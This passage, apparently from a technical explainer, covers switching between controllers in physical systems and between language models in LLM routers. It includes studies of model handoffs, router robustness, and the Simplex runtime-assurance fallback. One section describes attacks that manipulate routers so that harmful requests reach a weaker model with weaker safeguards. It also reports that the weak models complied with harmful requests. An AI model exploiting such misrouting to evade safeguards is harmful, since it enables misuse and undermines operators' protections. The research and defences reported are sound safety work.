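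After a single flag, the weaker model stays selected until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which describes similar fallbacks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again. The classifier also reads files, search results and the model's memory, so text the user did not write can trigger it.

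In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT for emotionally sensitive conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it switches to a more careful model for individual messages and only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). This limits how long a false alarm lasts, but it may also cause more frequent model changes within a conversation.

### When a wrong choice affects later ones

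Changing models halfway through a task is like changing controllers, because the new model continues from the state the old one left. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of switching models in 58,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automated tests. They used a weak and a strong Claude model (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and a weak and a strong GPT model (GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol).

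The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task when the weak model started. In the last row, the agent discards all of the weak model's work, but the cost still includes that work.

| Approach | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model only | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model only | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
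| Switch to strong, keep full transcript | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Switch to strong, keep only the code edits | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Restart with strong model | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

With the full transcript, the strong model closed less than half of the quality gap. Removing the transcript helped, probably because the strong model was no longer building on the weak model's mistakes. For the Claude pair, starting again was cheaper and more successful than continuing with the full transcript. A physical system such as an aircraft cannot start again from the moment before the wrong controller took over.

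This is roughly what happens if a difficulty router detects too late that a task is hard. A risk router more often causes the opposite switch, from a strong model to a weaker one. With the full transcript, this switch reduced the share of solved tasks from 75.8% to 65.6% for Claude and from 85.8% to 81.0% for GPT. In this direction, removing the transcript lowered the share further, to 60.9% for Claude and 75.4% for GPT.

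These rules do not apply to every kind of task. When users revealed their requirements gradually, switching from the weak model to the strong one recovered 86% of the quality gap for the Claude pair. In web research, the same switch recovered 96% for the GPT pair. An engineer therefore can't use one recovery rate for all tasks in the way that the mismatch budget uses one decay rate for a physical system.

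Switching models for even one reply can affect performance. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last. They tried all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on two benchmarks. On a test of following instructions, switching changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with having the last model write the whole conversation.

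The effect was statistically significant for 16 pairs on one benchmark and 18 on the other, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Some models improved because they continued a stronger model's good formatting. Others repeated earlier mistakes even when the text containing the right answer was still in their context.

Both studies switched models only once per task, at fixed points. They show how a switch affects the work that follows, but not whether the changed transcript makes a router more likely to choose the wrong model again. As of October 2026, no published study appears to measure this effect.

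A router's errors can also affect its later training. GPT-5's router is trained continuously on when users switch models, their preferences and measured correctness. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a router that receives a score only for the model it chose, as a deployed router normally would. If such a router avoids a model that would have done well, its training data may never show this.

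Suppose a router tries the cheap model five times on each type of request, and keeps using it only if at least four answers are good. If the cheap model succeeds 90% of the time, it will fail this trial for about 8% of request types. The router then sends those types to the expensive model permanently and collects no evidence that could correct the mistake. The mistake of keeping a bad model tends to be corrected, because the router keeps getting bad answers from it.

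Occasionally choosing a model at random would expose the hidden mistakes, but some answers would be worse or more expensive. It also appears that nobody has measured whether routers in real services develop such habits. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a related bias in routers that predict a score for each model. As the budget increases, they choose the most expensive model too often, even when a cheaper one would be good enough.

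### How well routers cope with unfamiliar requests

Kassem and colleagues tested in April 2025 whether difficulty routers really respond to difficulty. They collected simple tasks that a weak model could do as well as a strong one, and measured how often each router chose the strong model anyway. They also included requests for harmful content:

| Router | Simple code | Simple mathematics | Harmful requests |
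|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 92% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 69% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 10% |

The open-source routers chose a model mostly by topic. They sent almost all mathematics and programming requests to the strong model, however easy. Adding mathematical or programming keywords to other kinds of request changed the route in 98% of cases on average.

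The last column shows a conflict between routing by difficulty and routing by risk. Harmful requests can look easy, so most of the routers sent them to the weak model, which in one test complied with every harmful request. The strong model refused all of them when they were written plainly. Using a weaker model protects against misuse only if the misuse requires abilities that model lacks. If both models can do what is asked and the danger is that one will comply, the weaker model may be riskier.

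These tests used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) measures robustness more systematically, as the share of reworded requests that the router sends to the same model as the original. The rewordings range from small surface changes to complete reformulations. A router that always chose the same model would get a perfect score, so the measure needs to be read alongside the quality of the answers.

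How much accuracy a router loses on unfamiliar requests depends on how unfamiliar they are. *LLM Router* (2026) tests a router that reads a language model's internal activity while the model processes a request. When trained on science and engineering questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences, the router was only 0.74 percentage points less accurate than in a comparison without this shift. Its accuracy fell by 11.43 points when it was tested on a very difficult exam whose questions had all been removed from the training data.

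Two studies from October 2026 raise doubts about whether routing is worthwhile under such conditions. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar requests when only quality counted. To beat it, a router has to find the requests on which the best model fails and a generally worse one succeeds. Some of those cases may be luck, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

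In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied routers that try to choose the model least likely to produce harmful output. They tested the routers on types of harmful request missing from the training data. When routers chose between two models, 22.3% of the outputs were harmful on average, compared with 23.0% for the single model that had done best in training. With 44 models, the figures were 8.2% and 11.3%. In 82% to 91% of the model combinations, the router sent every test request to the model that had done best in training.

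Bhatti and Vaddina also point out that one major routing benchmark chooses the best single model from the test results, which nobody can do before deployment. This does no harm in the benchmark's own setting, but in their tests on unfamiliar types of request it made routers look worse than they were. Even with a fair comparison, the benefit of routing was small. Router builders should therefore compare their router with one well-chosen model, on types of request that were not used to build the router or choose the model.

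### Deliberate misrouting

An attacker may want a router to make mistakes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, distinguish three goals: raising the operator's costs by sending simple requests to the strong model, lowering quality by sending hard ones to the weak model, and getting harmful requests to a model with weaker safeguards. They tested four RouteLLM routers against existing attacks. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) belongs to the same line of research.

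All three kinds of attack could work, and raising costs was the easiest. On nearly every benchmark, one router based on a language model sent all of the attacker's requests to the strong model. Zhang and colleagues had set each router to send half of the requests there when it was not under attack.

The consequences of sending a question to the wrong model depend on how much the models differ. In tests on school mathematics problems, the strong model scored 58% and the weak one 14%, so forcing hard questions to the weak model could make the service much less accurate. On harmful prompts, attacks succeeded about 10% of the time with the strong model and 76% with the weak one.

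Zhang and colleagues' defence, RerouteGuard, is a detector that checks each request before it reaches the router. It compares the request with several known normal ones and decides by majority vote whether it belongs to the same category. They report that it was more than 99% accurate overall, detected all the existing attacks they tested and had an average false-positive rate below 2.5%.

These are the developers' own results for known attacks. An attacker who can repeatedly test requests against the detector may find other attacks that it misses. False positives can also outnumber attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and the detector flags 2.5% of normal requests, it will flag about 25 harmless requests for every attack.

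### Guarantees that survive an attacker

A router's average error rate depends on which requests people send. A router may be right on 95% of ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds one request in the other 5% can send it repeatedly, and the router will be wrong every time. The measured error rate is still correct for ordinary users, but it is almost useless for predicting how often the router will fail on an attacker's requests.

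The mean-square test for physical systems has the same problem, because it treats the recogniser's mistakes as random. The system with the reversible actuator easily passes that test when 5% of its choices are wrong and the errors are independent. At ten choices a second, that is about 50 errors in 100 seconds. If an attacker can place all 50 in a row, the error rate is still 5%, but the wrong controller acts for five seconds and the deviation grows by a factor of nearly 500 million.

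The mismatch budget limits the total time under the wrong controller and the length of each burst. The proof covers every pattern of errors within those limits, including the worst one an attacker could choose, so the errors need not be random. For the reversible system, the earlier burst limit keeps the deviation within five times its starting value, whoever causes the errors.

But setting a budget does not stop an attacker from exceeding it. The engineer has to enforce the limit with a mechanism the attacker cannot influence, and testing the recogniser's accuracy again does not enforce it.

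An operator can limit the cost of a difficulty router quite easily. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one and each user may send it at most 10% of their requests, a user's total cost can't exceed 3.4 times what the cheap model alone would cost, provided all requests are equally long. An attacker could get around this limit with very long requests. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if 2% of requests go to the strong model and are 100 times longer than the rest, the router's saving shrinks from a factor of about 17 to about 1.5. A cap on spending is therefore safer than a cap on the number of requests.

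It is harder to set an acceptable number of routing errors for harmful requests, because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. The acceptable number is then zero, which is impossible to guarantee with a router known to make errors. Each model that an attacker could reach therefore needs its own safeguards, adequate for the requests it might receive.

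## Designing controllers that tolerate the wrong choice

A wrong choice does less harm if the chosen controller also stabilises the current regime. Engineers can design the controllers to do this without improving the recogniser. Doing so usually reduces performance somewhat, and some well-known designs protect only against instability caused by the switching itself.

### Controllers that also cover neighbouring regimes

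Suppose we add a third regime, for medium speed, to the toy aircraft, whose deviation *x* becomes (1.3 − *bk*)*x* at each step. In this regime *b* = 0.2, and its controller has *k* = 5. A confusion table records how often each controller acts in each regime. The one below uses invented percentages and also gives the factor by which each pairing multiplies the deviation.

| | Slow-flight controller (*k* = 10) | Medium-speed controller (*k* = 5) | Fast-flight controller (*k* = 2.5) |
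|---|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | 90% of the time, factor 0.3 | 9%, 0.8 | 1%, 1.05 |
| Medium speed | 5%, −0.7 | 90%, 0.3 | 5%, 0.8 |
| Fast flight | 1%, −2.7 | 9%, −0.7 | 90%, 0.3 |

The most common confusions, between neighbouring speeds, are already harmless. Only confusions between slow and fast flight let the deviation grow, and the one in the bottom left corner of the table is far worse than the other. It matters even at a frequency of 1%, because the errors may occur in a row. The table should also include late recognition, since every possible change of regime adds a pairing of the old controller with the new regime, even if the recogniser never mistakes one regime for another.

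The engineer repairs a bad cell by changing the controller in that column. Lowering the slow-flight gain from 10 to 5.5 changes its factor in fast flight from −2.7 to −0.9, so five steps with the wrong controller now shrink the deviation by about 40%. But the factor in slow flight rises from 0.3 to 0.75, so a deviation takes 17 steps instead of 4 to fall below 1% of its initial size, and steady random gusts produce about twice the variance.

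The opposite mismatch, using the fast-flight controller in slow flight, can be fixed with a smaller trade-off. Raising the fast-flight gain to 3.5 gives a factor of 0.95 in slow flight and −0.1 in fast flight. The aircraft then settles faster than before in fast flight, but the commands are 40% larger for the same deviation.

With both changes, every controller stabilises every regime. But the medium-speed controller could then fly the aircraft alone, with a factor of 0.8 in slow flight compared with 0.75 for the specialised controller. Protecting against every possible error removes most of the reason for having several controllers. It is better to protect only against the pairings that can occur, and to keep the faster controllers if, for example, an airspeed sensor reliably rules out confusion between slow and fast flight.

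This approach suits systems in which a few confusions are dangerous and the confused regimes are similar enough for one controller to handle both. It cannot work for the reversible system, because no single gain stabilises both regimes.

### One Lyapunov function for every pairing

With a single state variable, the system remains stable under switching if every pairing is stable, because *x*² then falls under all of them. With several state variables, switching among stable pairings can still make the system diverge, as in the example with *A*₁ and *A*₂. The engineer can rule this out by designing all the controllers so that the same Lyapunov function decreases under every pairing.

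TU Delft's slides give the condition for matched pairs, assuming that the controller knows the regime. To tolerate wrong choices, the engineer applies the same condition to every pair of regime *p* and controller *q* that can occur:

(*A*ₚ + *B*ₚ*K*_q)ᵀ*P* + *P*(*A*ₚ + *B*ₚ*K*_q) < 0, with *P* > 0.

Here "< 0" means that all eigenvalues of the matrix are negative, and "> 0" that they are all positive. Both *P* and the gains *K*_q are unknown, and their product makes the problem hard to solve directly. Substituting *X* = *P*⁻¹ and *Y*_q = *K*_q*X* turns it into

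*A*ₚ*X* + *XA*ₚᵀ + *B*ₚ*Y*_q + *Y*_qᵀ*B*ₚᵀ < 0, with *X* > 0,

which is linear in the unknowns, so standard software can solve it. The gains are then *K*_q = *Y*_q*X*⁻¹. With ten regimes in a row and confusion only between neighbours, there are 28 such inequalities instead of 100.

If a solution exists, *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* decreases under every listed pairing of regime and controller. The system then stays stable however the regime and controller switch among these pairings, with no minimum dwell time, and the recogniser's accuracy affects only performance.

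Often there is no solution. The reversible system has none if the list includes both mismatched pairs. But the inequalities can also fail when every controller stabilises the regime. Paxman and Vinnicombe, in *Stability of Reset Switching Systems* (2003), give an example with a lightly damped spring, whose displacement *y* follows

*y*″ = −*y* − 0.2*y*′ + *u*.

The controls *u* = −2*y* and *u* = −4*y* each stabilise the system. But if the supervisor switches to the stronger control whenever the displacement peaks, and back to the weaker one whenever the speed peaks, the stronger control adds more speed on the way in than the weaker one removes on the way out. Each swing is then about 10% larger than the last.

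For two gains on this spring, a common function *x*ᵀ*Px* exists only if the natural frequencies of the two loops, √(1 + *k*), differ by less than the damping coefficient of 0.2. If the weaker gain is 2, the stronger one must be below about 2.7 for such a function to exist. However, the worst switching pattern makes the swings grow only when the stronger gain exceeds about 3.2. Between 2.7 and 3.2, the inequalities have no solution even though all switching is safe.

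This gap exists because *x*ᵀ*Px* is only one kind of Lyapunov function. *A separation principle for linear switching systems* (Blanchini, Miani and Mesquine, 2008) also uses functions whose level curves are polygons, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. Such a function exists whenever a linear system is stable under arbitrary switching. But there is no limit on how many sides it may need, and the exact stability test is NP-hard, so the computation can become impractically slow for large systems.

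An engineer who finds no solution can relax the inequality for the worst pairings. Replacing the zero on the right with *gX* lets *V* grow at a rate of at most *g* under those pairings, and replacing it with −*dX* for the others makes *V* fall at rate *d* or faster. The mismatch budget then limits the share of time in the worst pairings to *d*/(*d* + *g*), with no jump factor because every pairing uses the same *V*.

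A common Lyapunov function is the right choice when the regime or the recogniser's output may change too often for any dwell time to be realistic. When switches are known to be rare, separate functions and a dwell time usually allow faster controllers.

### Building controllers so that any switching is safe

An engineer can still switch freely between the two spring controls by implementing them differently. In *Switching Between Stabilizing Controllers* (2002), Hespanha and Morse consider a finite set of linear controllers, each of which stabilises the same linear system. They prove that the controllers' internal equations can be chosen so that the system stays stable under every switching pattern, without changing how each controller responds to its inputs when it acts alone.

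The construction is easiest to follow for a stable system with one command and one measurement. Let *H* describe how the measurement *y* responds to the command *u*, and let *K*ₚ be one of the controllers. In the closed loop, the command responds to the reference *r* according to

*S*ₚ = *K*ₚ / (1 + *K*ₚ*H*),

which is stable because *K*ₚ stabilises *H*. Instead of switching between the controllers *K*ₚ, the engineer builds a model of *H* into the software and computes

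*e* = (*r* − *y*) + *Hu*, then *u* = *S*ₚ*e*.

Solving these two equations for *u* gives *K*ₚ(*r* − *y*), so the overall controller is unchanged. The real measurement also contains *Hu*, which cancels the model's output and leaves only the reference, the noise, the effect of disturbances and some starting errors that die out in *e*. The choice of controller does not affect *e*, so the signal driving *S*ₚ is bounded whatever the supervisor does.

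Switching among the *S*ₚ could still cause instability, but they exist only in software, so the engineer can alter them more freely than a physical system. Each stable *S*ₚ has its own Lyapunov function, which a change of internal variables can turn into a plain sum of squares. All the *S*ₚ then share the same Lyapunov function. Alternatively, the software can reset the internal state of *S*ₚ to zero at every switch.

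For an unstable system, the engineer first adds a controller that stabilises it, then applies the same idea to the differences between that controller and the others. This way of writing every stabilising controller in terms of a stable *S*ₚ is called the Youla parameterisation.

Hespanha and Morse demonstrate the method on the roll angle of an aircraft. One controller is slow but rejects measurement noise, and the other is fast but sensitive to noise. In the simulation, strong noise lasts from second 18 to second 40. The system uses the fast controller until second 22, the slow one until second 42 and then the fast one again, so it combines quick response with good noise rejection. Hespanha and Morse chose the switching times by hand, since their point was that no choice of times could cause instability. The combined controller needs nine internal state variables, while each original controller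 needs three.

None of this helps when the acting controller doesn't stabilise the current regime. If the supervisor stays with that controller, the loop is unstable whatever internal variables are chosen. The cancellation also fails if the system has moved to a regime that responds according to *H*′, because *e* then contains the extra term (*H* − *H*′)*u* and the command feeds back into *e* again. Hespanha and Morse show that small differences between model and system are harmless, but the differences between regimes are rarely small.

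They left open what happens when the system itself switches. Blanchini and colleagues address this case for a controller that learns the current regime exactly and without delay. Their method uses functions of the form *x*ᵀ*Px* and requires solving two sets of matrix inequalities, one for the gains and one for an observer that estimates the state from the measurements. If both sets have solutions, the engineer can choose any controller that stabilises each regime and implement the chosen controllers so that the system stays stable however the regime changes.

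In one example from Blanchini and colleagues, two controllers are each optimal for their own regime, but the system diverges when the regime alternates every 0.1 seconds. With new internal equations for the same two controllers, it converges. They also describe a "switching manager" for systems that are stable in every fixed regime but not when the regime keeps changing. It affects the system only after a regime change.

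Blanchini and colleagues call the assumption of no delay acceptable for most systems, and leave delayed or inferred regimes for future work. For a supervisor that relies on a recogniser, that assumption excludes the main problem, which is that recognition can be late or wrong. These constructions are therefore the right choice when several controllers serve one regime, or when a direct signal such as gear position reports the regime immediately. They can also complement overlapping controllers, but the engineer must then check the mismatched pairings of controller and regime separately.

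### Resetting the controller at a switch

Many controllers have an internal state of their own, such as an integrator that adds up past errors. At a switch, the new controller has to start from some value, and a poor one causes a jolt. Paxman and Vinnicombe warn that simple rules, such as always starting from zero or copying the old controller's state, can perform very badly or even destabilise the system. An integrator may be supplying the constant force that holds a load in place, for example, and a reset to zero would drop the load. (The resets to zero in Hespanha and Morse's design are safe because they affect only *S*ₚ, which lies outside any feedback loop.)

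A better rule computes the new controller's state *x*_K from the state of the physical system, *x*_G. Let *V* be a Lyapunov function for the loop with the new controller, with its matrix *P* divided into blocks for the two states. The value of *x*_K that makes *V* as small as possible is

*x*_K = −*P*₂₂⁻¹*P*₂₁*x*_G.

For a single switch, the engineer can choose *P* so that *V* equals the total squared output of the remaining transient. The rule then gives the smallest possible transient.

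For repeated switching, Paxman and Vinnicombe also require the Lyapunov functions of the different loops to be the same once *x*_K is set to the value that minimises *V*. Each function then depends only on *x*_G. Under this requirement, a reset never raises the Lyapunov value, so every switching pattern is stable. They express the requirement as linear matrix inequalities, which software can use to compute the resets. If the physical system has only one state variable, resets that minimise quadratic Lyapunov functions always meet the requirement, because the minimised functions are all multiples of *x*_G² and the engineer can rescale them to match.

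The two spring controls have no internal state to reset, so Paxman and Vinnicombe rebuild them with extra internal states, using a method closely related to Hespanha and Morse's construction. The switching pattern that previously made the spring diverge no longer does so, but the spring takes more than 50 seconds to settle. Adding the resets makes it settle much faster. The improvement is slightly smaller, but still substantial, when an observer has to estimate *x*_G.

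*Bumpless transfer* aims only to avoid a sudden jump in the command. Suppose a controller applies *u* = −10*x* + *z*, where *z* is its integrator state, and the supervisor switches to *u* = −2.5*x* + *z* at *x* = 0.2. The command would jump by 1.5, but lowering *z* by 1.5 at the switch prevents this.

Bumpless transfer starts the new controller from the old controller's last command. This protects actuators and passengers from a sudden change, but it doesn't make the new controller suitable. It is best for planned switches between controllers that both suit the regime. It may be the wrong aim when the supervisor is correcting a mistake, because if the wrong controller has driven the actuator to its limit, the right one starts from that extreme command. Resetting the new controller based on the state of the physical system discards that command, so it is better for recovering from a wrong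 choice, provided the engineer can measure or estimate that state well.

### Blending the controllers' commands

Blending the commands with a soft gate makes a wrong judgement less extreme. In the reversible system, giving weight *w* to the matched controller and the rest to the other produces

d*x*/d*t* = (4 − 6*w*)*x*.

Blending controllers softens mistakes but also slows recovery. If the gate gives the wrong controller 75% of the weight, *x* grows at rate 2.5, compared with 4 when the gate selects that controller outright. If the gate gives the right controller 75%, *x* decays at rate 0.5 instead of 2.

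Even so, the blend makes *x* decay as fast as in a typical run with a recogniser that is wrong at random 25% of the time, and it avoids the rare large excursions which that recogniser causes.

*Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (Ubukata, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that favour blending for a different kind of task. The program searches through possible sequences of events in a simplified air-traffic system to find rules that prevent collisions, and learned experts decide which event to explore next. The researchers trained the experts on problems with two or three aircraft and up to three altitude levels, then tested them on all 225 combinations of 1 to 15 aircraft and 1 to 15 altitude levels.

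A single expert succeeded only in a narrow band around its training conditions. Mixtures solved more problems within the limit of 10,000 steps than any single expert, and most of the gain came from the first two or three experts. The weights depended on how well each expert had done on similar problems and how decisive it was at the start. They stayed fixed throughout the search, which rules out flicker. Ubukata and colleagues compared the mixtures with single experts rather than with a gate that selects one expert for each problem, so the benefit may come from knowing which experts suit a problem rather than from mixing them.

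Success in this task doesn't carry over to feedback control. The program adds up the experts' probabilities and picks the event with the highest total, so the result is always one of the available events. Averaging continuous commands can produce a command that no expert proposed. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average command steers straight into it.

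Blending can also destabilise a system that each controller stabilises alone. One example is a system with two states and a separate command for each, d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *u*. One controller adds ten times *x*₂ to the first state's rate of change, and the other adds ten times *x*₁ to the second's. The closed loops are *A*₁ and *A*₂, so their equal blend is the unstable average from the two-matrix calculation. Even weights of 90% and 10% make the state grow at rate 2.

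The failure can also occur when a single command controls every state. Suppose that command sets the rate at which acceleration changes, *x*‴ = *u*. A controller *u* = −*ax* − *bx*′ − *cx*″ with positive gains stabilises this system if and only if *bc* > *a*. Gains (*a*, *b*, *c*) of (20, 5, 5) stabilise it, since 25 > 20, and so do gains of (0.5, 1, 1), since 1 > 0.5. Their equal blend, (10.25, 3, 3), does not, because 9 < 10.25.

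A common Lyapunov function *V* removes the danger. The closed loop under a blend of state-feedback gains is the weighted average of the separate closed loops, so if *V* falls under each of them in the current regime, it also falls under the blend, whatever the weights and even if they change constantly. If the controllers all stabilise one regime but share no such function, the engineer can run Hespanha and Morse's *S*ₚ in parallel and blend the outputs of the *S*ₚ. With an accurate model, the weights do not affect *e*, so the blended command stays bounded.

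Blending is therefore a good choice for discrete decisions where a poor step only wastes time, and for controllers that have passed one of these two checks. Without such a check, testing each controller separately reveals little about how the blend behaves, so the engineer should test the blend itself over the whole range of weights the gate can produce.

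## Holding, falling back and confirming when recognition is uncertain

Some pairs of regimes have no controller that suits both, so a supervisor needs a rule for when the current regime is uncertain. It can hold, keeping the present controller. It can switch to a fallback, a cautious controller that performs worse than the right specialised controller but does less damage than the wrong one. Or it can confirm, switching only once further evidence supports the change.

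Each of these options carries some risk, because some controller is always acting. In the reversible system, half a second under the wrong controller makes *x* grow about sevenfold, whether the supervisor kept the old controller too long or switched because of a false alarm.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Suppose that, until the next decision, the right specialised controller costs 1, the wrong one 100 and the fallback 10, in whatever unit the engineer uses for harm. If the recogniser's choice is right with probability *p*, following it costs on average

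*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 100 = 100 − 99*p*.

This is below 10 only if *p* exceeds 90/99, or about 91%. In general, with costs *R* for the right controller, *W* for the wrong one and *F* for the fallback, the supervisor should use the specialised controller only if

*p* > (*W* − *F*) / (*W* − *R*).

If the penalty for a wrong choice is 1,000 rather than 100, the threshold rises to 99.1%. If instead the penalty for using the fallback is 50 rather than 10, the threshold drops to about 51%, because a poor fallback is seldom worth using.

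With more than two regimes, the supervisor must also take into account which other regimes are possible. Suppose the recogniser of the toy aircraft is 85% sure of slow flight. If the other 15% is medium speed, the slow-flight controller is safe either way, since it multiplies the deviation by 0.3 or −0.7. If the other 15% is fast flight, it could multiply the deviation by −2.7, making it grow. The engineer should therefore calculate the expected cost of every controller over all the possible regimes and add the fallback as a column in the table of controllers and regimes.

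The threshold also depends on how long the choice has to stand. The reversible system has no stabilising fallback, but sending no command at all limits the growth of *V* = *x*² to a rate of 2, compared with 8 under the wrong controller. If the aim is to minimise the expected *V* at the next decision, the specialised controller is the better choice above these levels of confidence:

| Time until the next decision | Confidence needed |
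|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 65% |
| 0.5 s | 95% |
| 1 s | 99.8% |

A supervisor that can correct itself quickly needs its fallback less often. While the fallback sends no commands, the supervisor also cannot tell the two regimes apart from measurements, because they differ only in how they respond to commands. It would have to add a probing signal to get the evidence it needs to leave the fallback.

### Calibration

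The cost rule works only if *p* comes from a *calibrated* recogniser, one that is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and likewise at every other level. If the recogniser is right only 85% of the time when it reports 95%, the average cost of following it is 15.85, and the supervisor should have used the fallback.

Engineers check calibration by sorting labelled test decisions into groups by reported confidence and counting how many in each group were right. Temperature scaling, a common fix for an overconfident neural network, divides all its scores by a constant chosen using data held back from training. If there are two regimes and one scores 4 higher than the other, the softmax function gives it 98% confidence. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces this to 88%, which is below the 91% threshold. The same regime still scores higher, but the supervisor now uses the fallback.

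A recogniser can be calibrated on average but overconfident in particular conditions. Suppose it reports 95% confidence in every decision, but is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 75% of the time in icing. If five sixths of its decisions are made in clear weather and the rest in icing, it is right 95% of the time and so perfectly calibrated overall. In icing, however, following it gives an average loss of about 26, more than twice that of the fallback. Calibration can also fail when operating conditions differ from those in the test data.

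### Sets of possible regimes

A recogniser can report a set of regimes that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability, instead of naming a single regime with a probability. *Conformal prediction* adapts almost any recogniser to do this. In its simplest form, the engineer keeps *n* labelled examples out of training and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the recogniser assigns to its true regime. The engineer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the score *q* in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of misses. In operation, the recogniser reports every regime to which it assigns a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

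With 99 examples and α = 10%, *q* is the 90th score. If *q* is 0.8, the set includes every regime with a probability of at least 20%. If the probabilities are 70% for slow flight, 25% for medium speed and 5% for fast flight, the set contains slow flight and medium speed.

If the new example comes from the same source as the set-aside ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. This guarantees that the set contains the true regime with probability at least 1 − α, even if the recogniser's own probabilities are badly wrong, although a bad recogniser produces larger sets.

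The supervisor can then choose a controller that stabilises every regime in the set. The slow-flight controller stabilises both slow and medium speed. Only the medium-speed controller stabilises all three speeds, so it is a natural fallback for this aircraft.

This guarantee is also an average over all decisions. A fault that accounts for 1% of decisions could be missing from the set every time it occurs, and the sets would still contain the true regime 99% of the time. The engineer can prevent this by ranking the scores separately for each regime, but a useful 99% guarantee then needs at least 99 examples of each regime, including the rare fault.

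Consecutive measurements from one flight also resemble each other, so they are not independent examples, and misses may come in runs. If the engineer has records of many comparable flights, it is safer to give each flight a single score, the highest that occurred during it. The guarantee then covers the whole of a new flight, though the sets will usually be larger.

### Regimes the recogniser has never seen

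A conformal set can contain only regimes on the recogniser's list, and even a calibrated recogniser divides all its confidence among those regimes. Detecting an unseen regime requires a test that can reject every regime on the list.

One such test stores *n* prediction errors from labelled operation in each known regime. When a new error arrives, it calculates for each regime

(1 + number of stored errors at least as large as the new one) / (*n* + 1).

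If this value is below α for every regime on the list, the supervisor classifies the regime as unknown. As long as operation in a known regime still resembles the stored data, the probability of a false alarm is at most α per decision.

There is no matching guarantee that the supervisor will detect a new regime, because the new one may look like an old one. In the toy aircraft, damage that halves the elevator's effect at medium speed gives *b* = 0.1, exactly as in slow flight. Mistaking this damage for slow flight is harmless, because the slow-flight controller is the right one for both. The fast-flight controller stabilises the toy aircraft for any *b* between 0.12 and 0.92, a range that includes many regimes nobody has listed. An unfamiliar regime is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and the supervisor needs to determine whether the system can still recover.

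### Simplex: checking whether the state can still recover

The *Simplex* architecture, a form of *runtime assurance*, pairs an untrusted controller that performs well with a simpler fallback that engineers have verified. A monitor switches between them, letting the untrusted controller act only while the fallback could still recover the system if it took over at the next check.

In the normal regime of the reversible system, d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, with commands limited to between −1 and 1. A fallback that pushes toward zero at full strength will recover from any state with |*x*| < 1. In the worst case, the untrusted controller pushes outward at full strength between checks. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, this can take *x* from 0.81 to 1, so the monitor can leave the untrusted controller in charge while |*x*| is below 0.8. If it checked only every half second, it would have to intervene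 when |*x*| reached 0.21.

The margin also has to cover disturbances. If an outside force can add as much as 0.2 to the rate of change, the fallback can recover only from |*x*| < 0.8, and the monitor has to switch to it when |*x*| reaches about 0.61.

The rule needs no regime label, and it applies equally whether the untrusted controller is badly trained, wrongly chosen or under attack. But the calculation assumes that the fallback works. If the actuator reverses, the same fallback pushes *x* away from zero, and the only recoverable starting point is zero itself. Simplex therefore removes the need to recognise the regime only if one fallback can handle every regime that may occur and the monitor's limit holds in all of them.

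Fallbacks between language models have no comparable limit, because nobody can calculate from which point in a conversation a safer model could still recover.

### Returning from the fallback

Once the fallback has brought the system back under control, the supervisor has to decide when to switch back to the better controller. With a single confidence threshold of 91%, the supervisor would switch back and forth between the two whenever the confidence fluctuated around that level.

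Kloos and Majumdar, in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades* (2013), study switching between a proven controller and a newer, better one that engineers haven't fully verified. Each stabilises the system when it acts alone, but only the old one is known to respect a safety limit. The supervisor must switch to the old controller whenever the new one is about to break that limit, so it can choose only when to switch back.

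One solution is to count time steps after each forced switch, when safety requires a return to the old controller. If stability requires an average dwell time of ρ steps, where ρ is a whole number, the supervisor can then stay with the old controller for 2ρ − 1 steps. Even if the new controller ran for only one step before the forced switch, the two periods together last at least 2ρ steps, which is enough for two switches. A refined version also counts the steps under the new controller, so a long undisturbed run allows a shorter wait after the next forced switch. Both versions return to the old controller immediately when safety requires it and wait only before leaving it.

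In the first simulated example, the safety limit lets the new controller run for at most seven steps at a time. A supervisor that checks only safety uses the new controller 75% of the time, but the system becomes unstable. The stability calculation requires an average dwell time of 45 steps. With the refined rule the system is stable, but the new controller acts only 6.3% of the time. No rule with the same dwell time could use it much more, since seven steps in every 90 (two switches at 45 steps each) is 7.8%.

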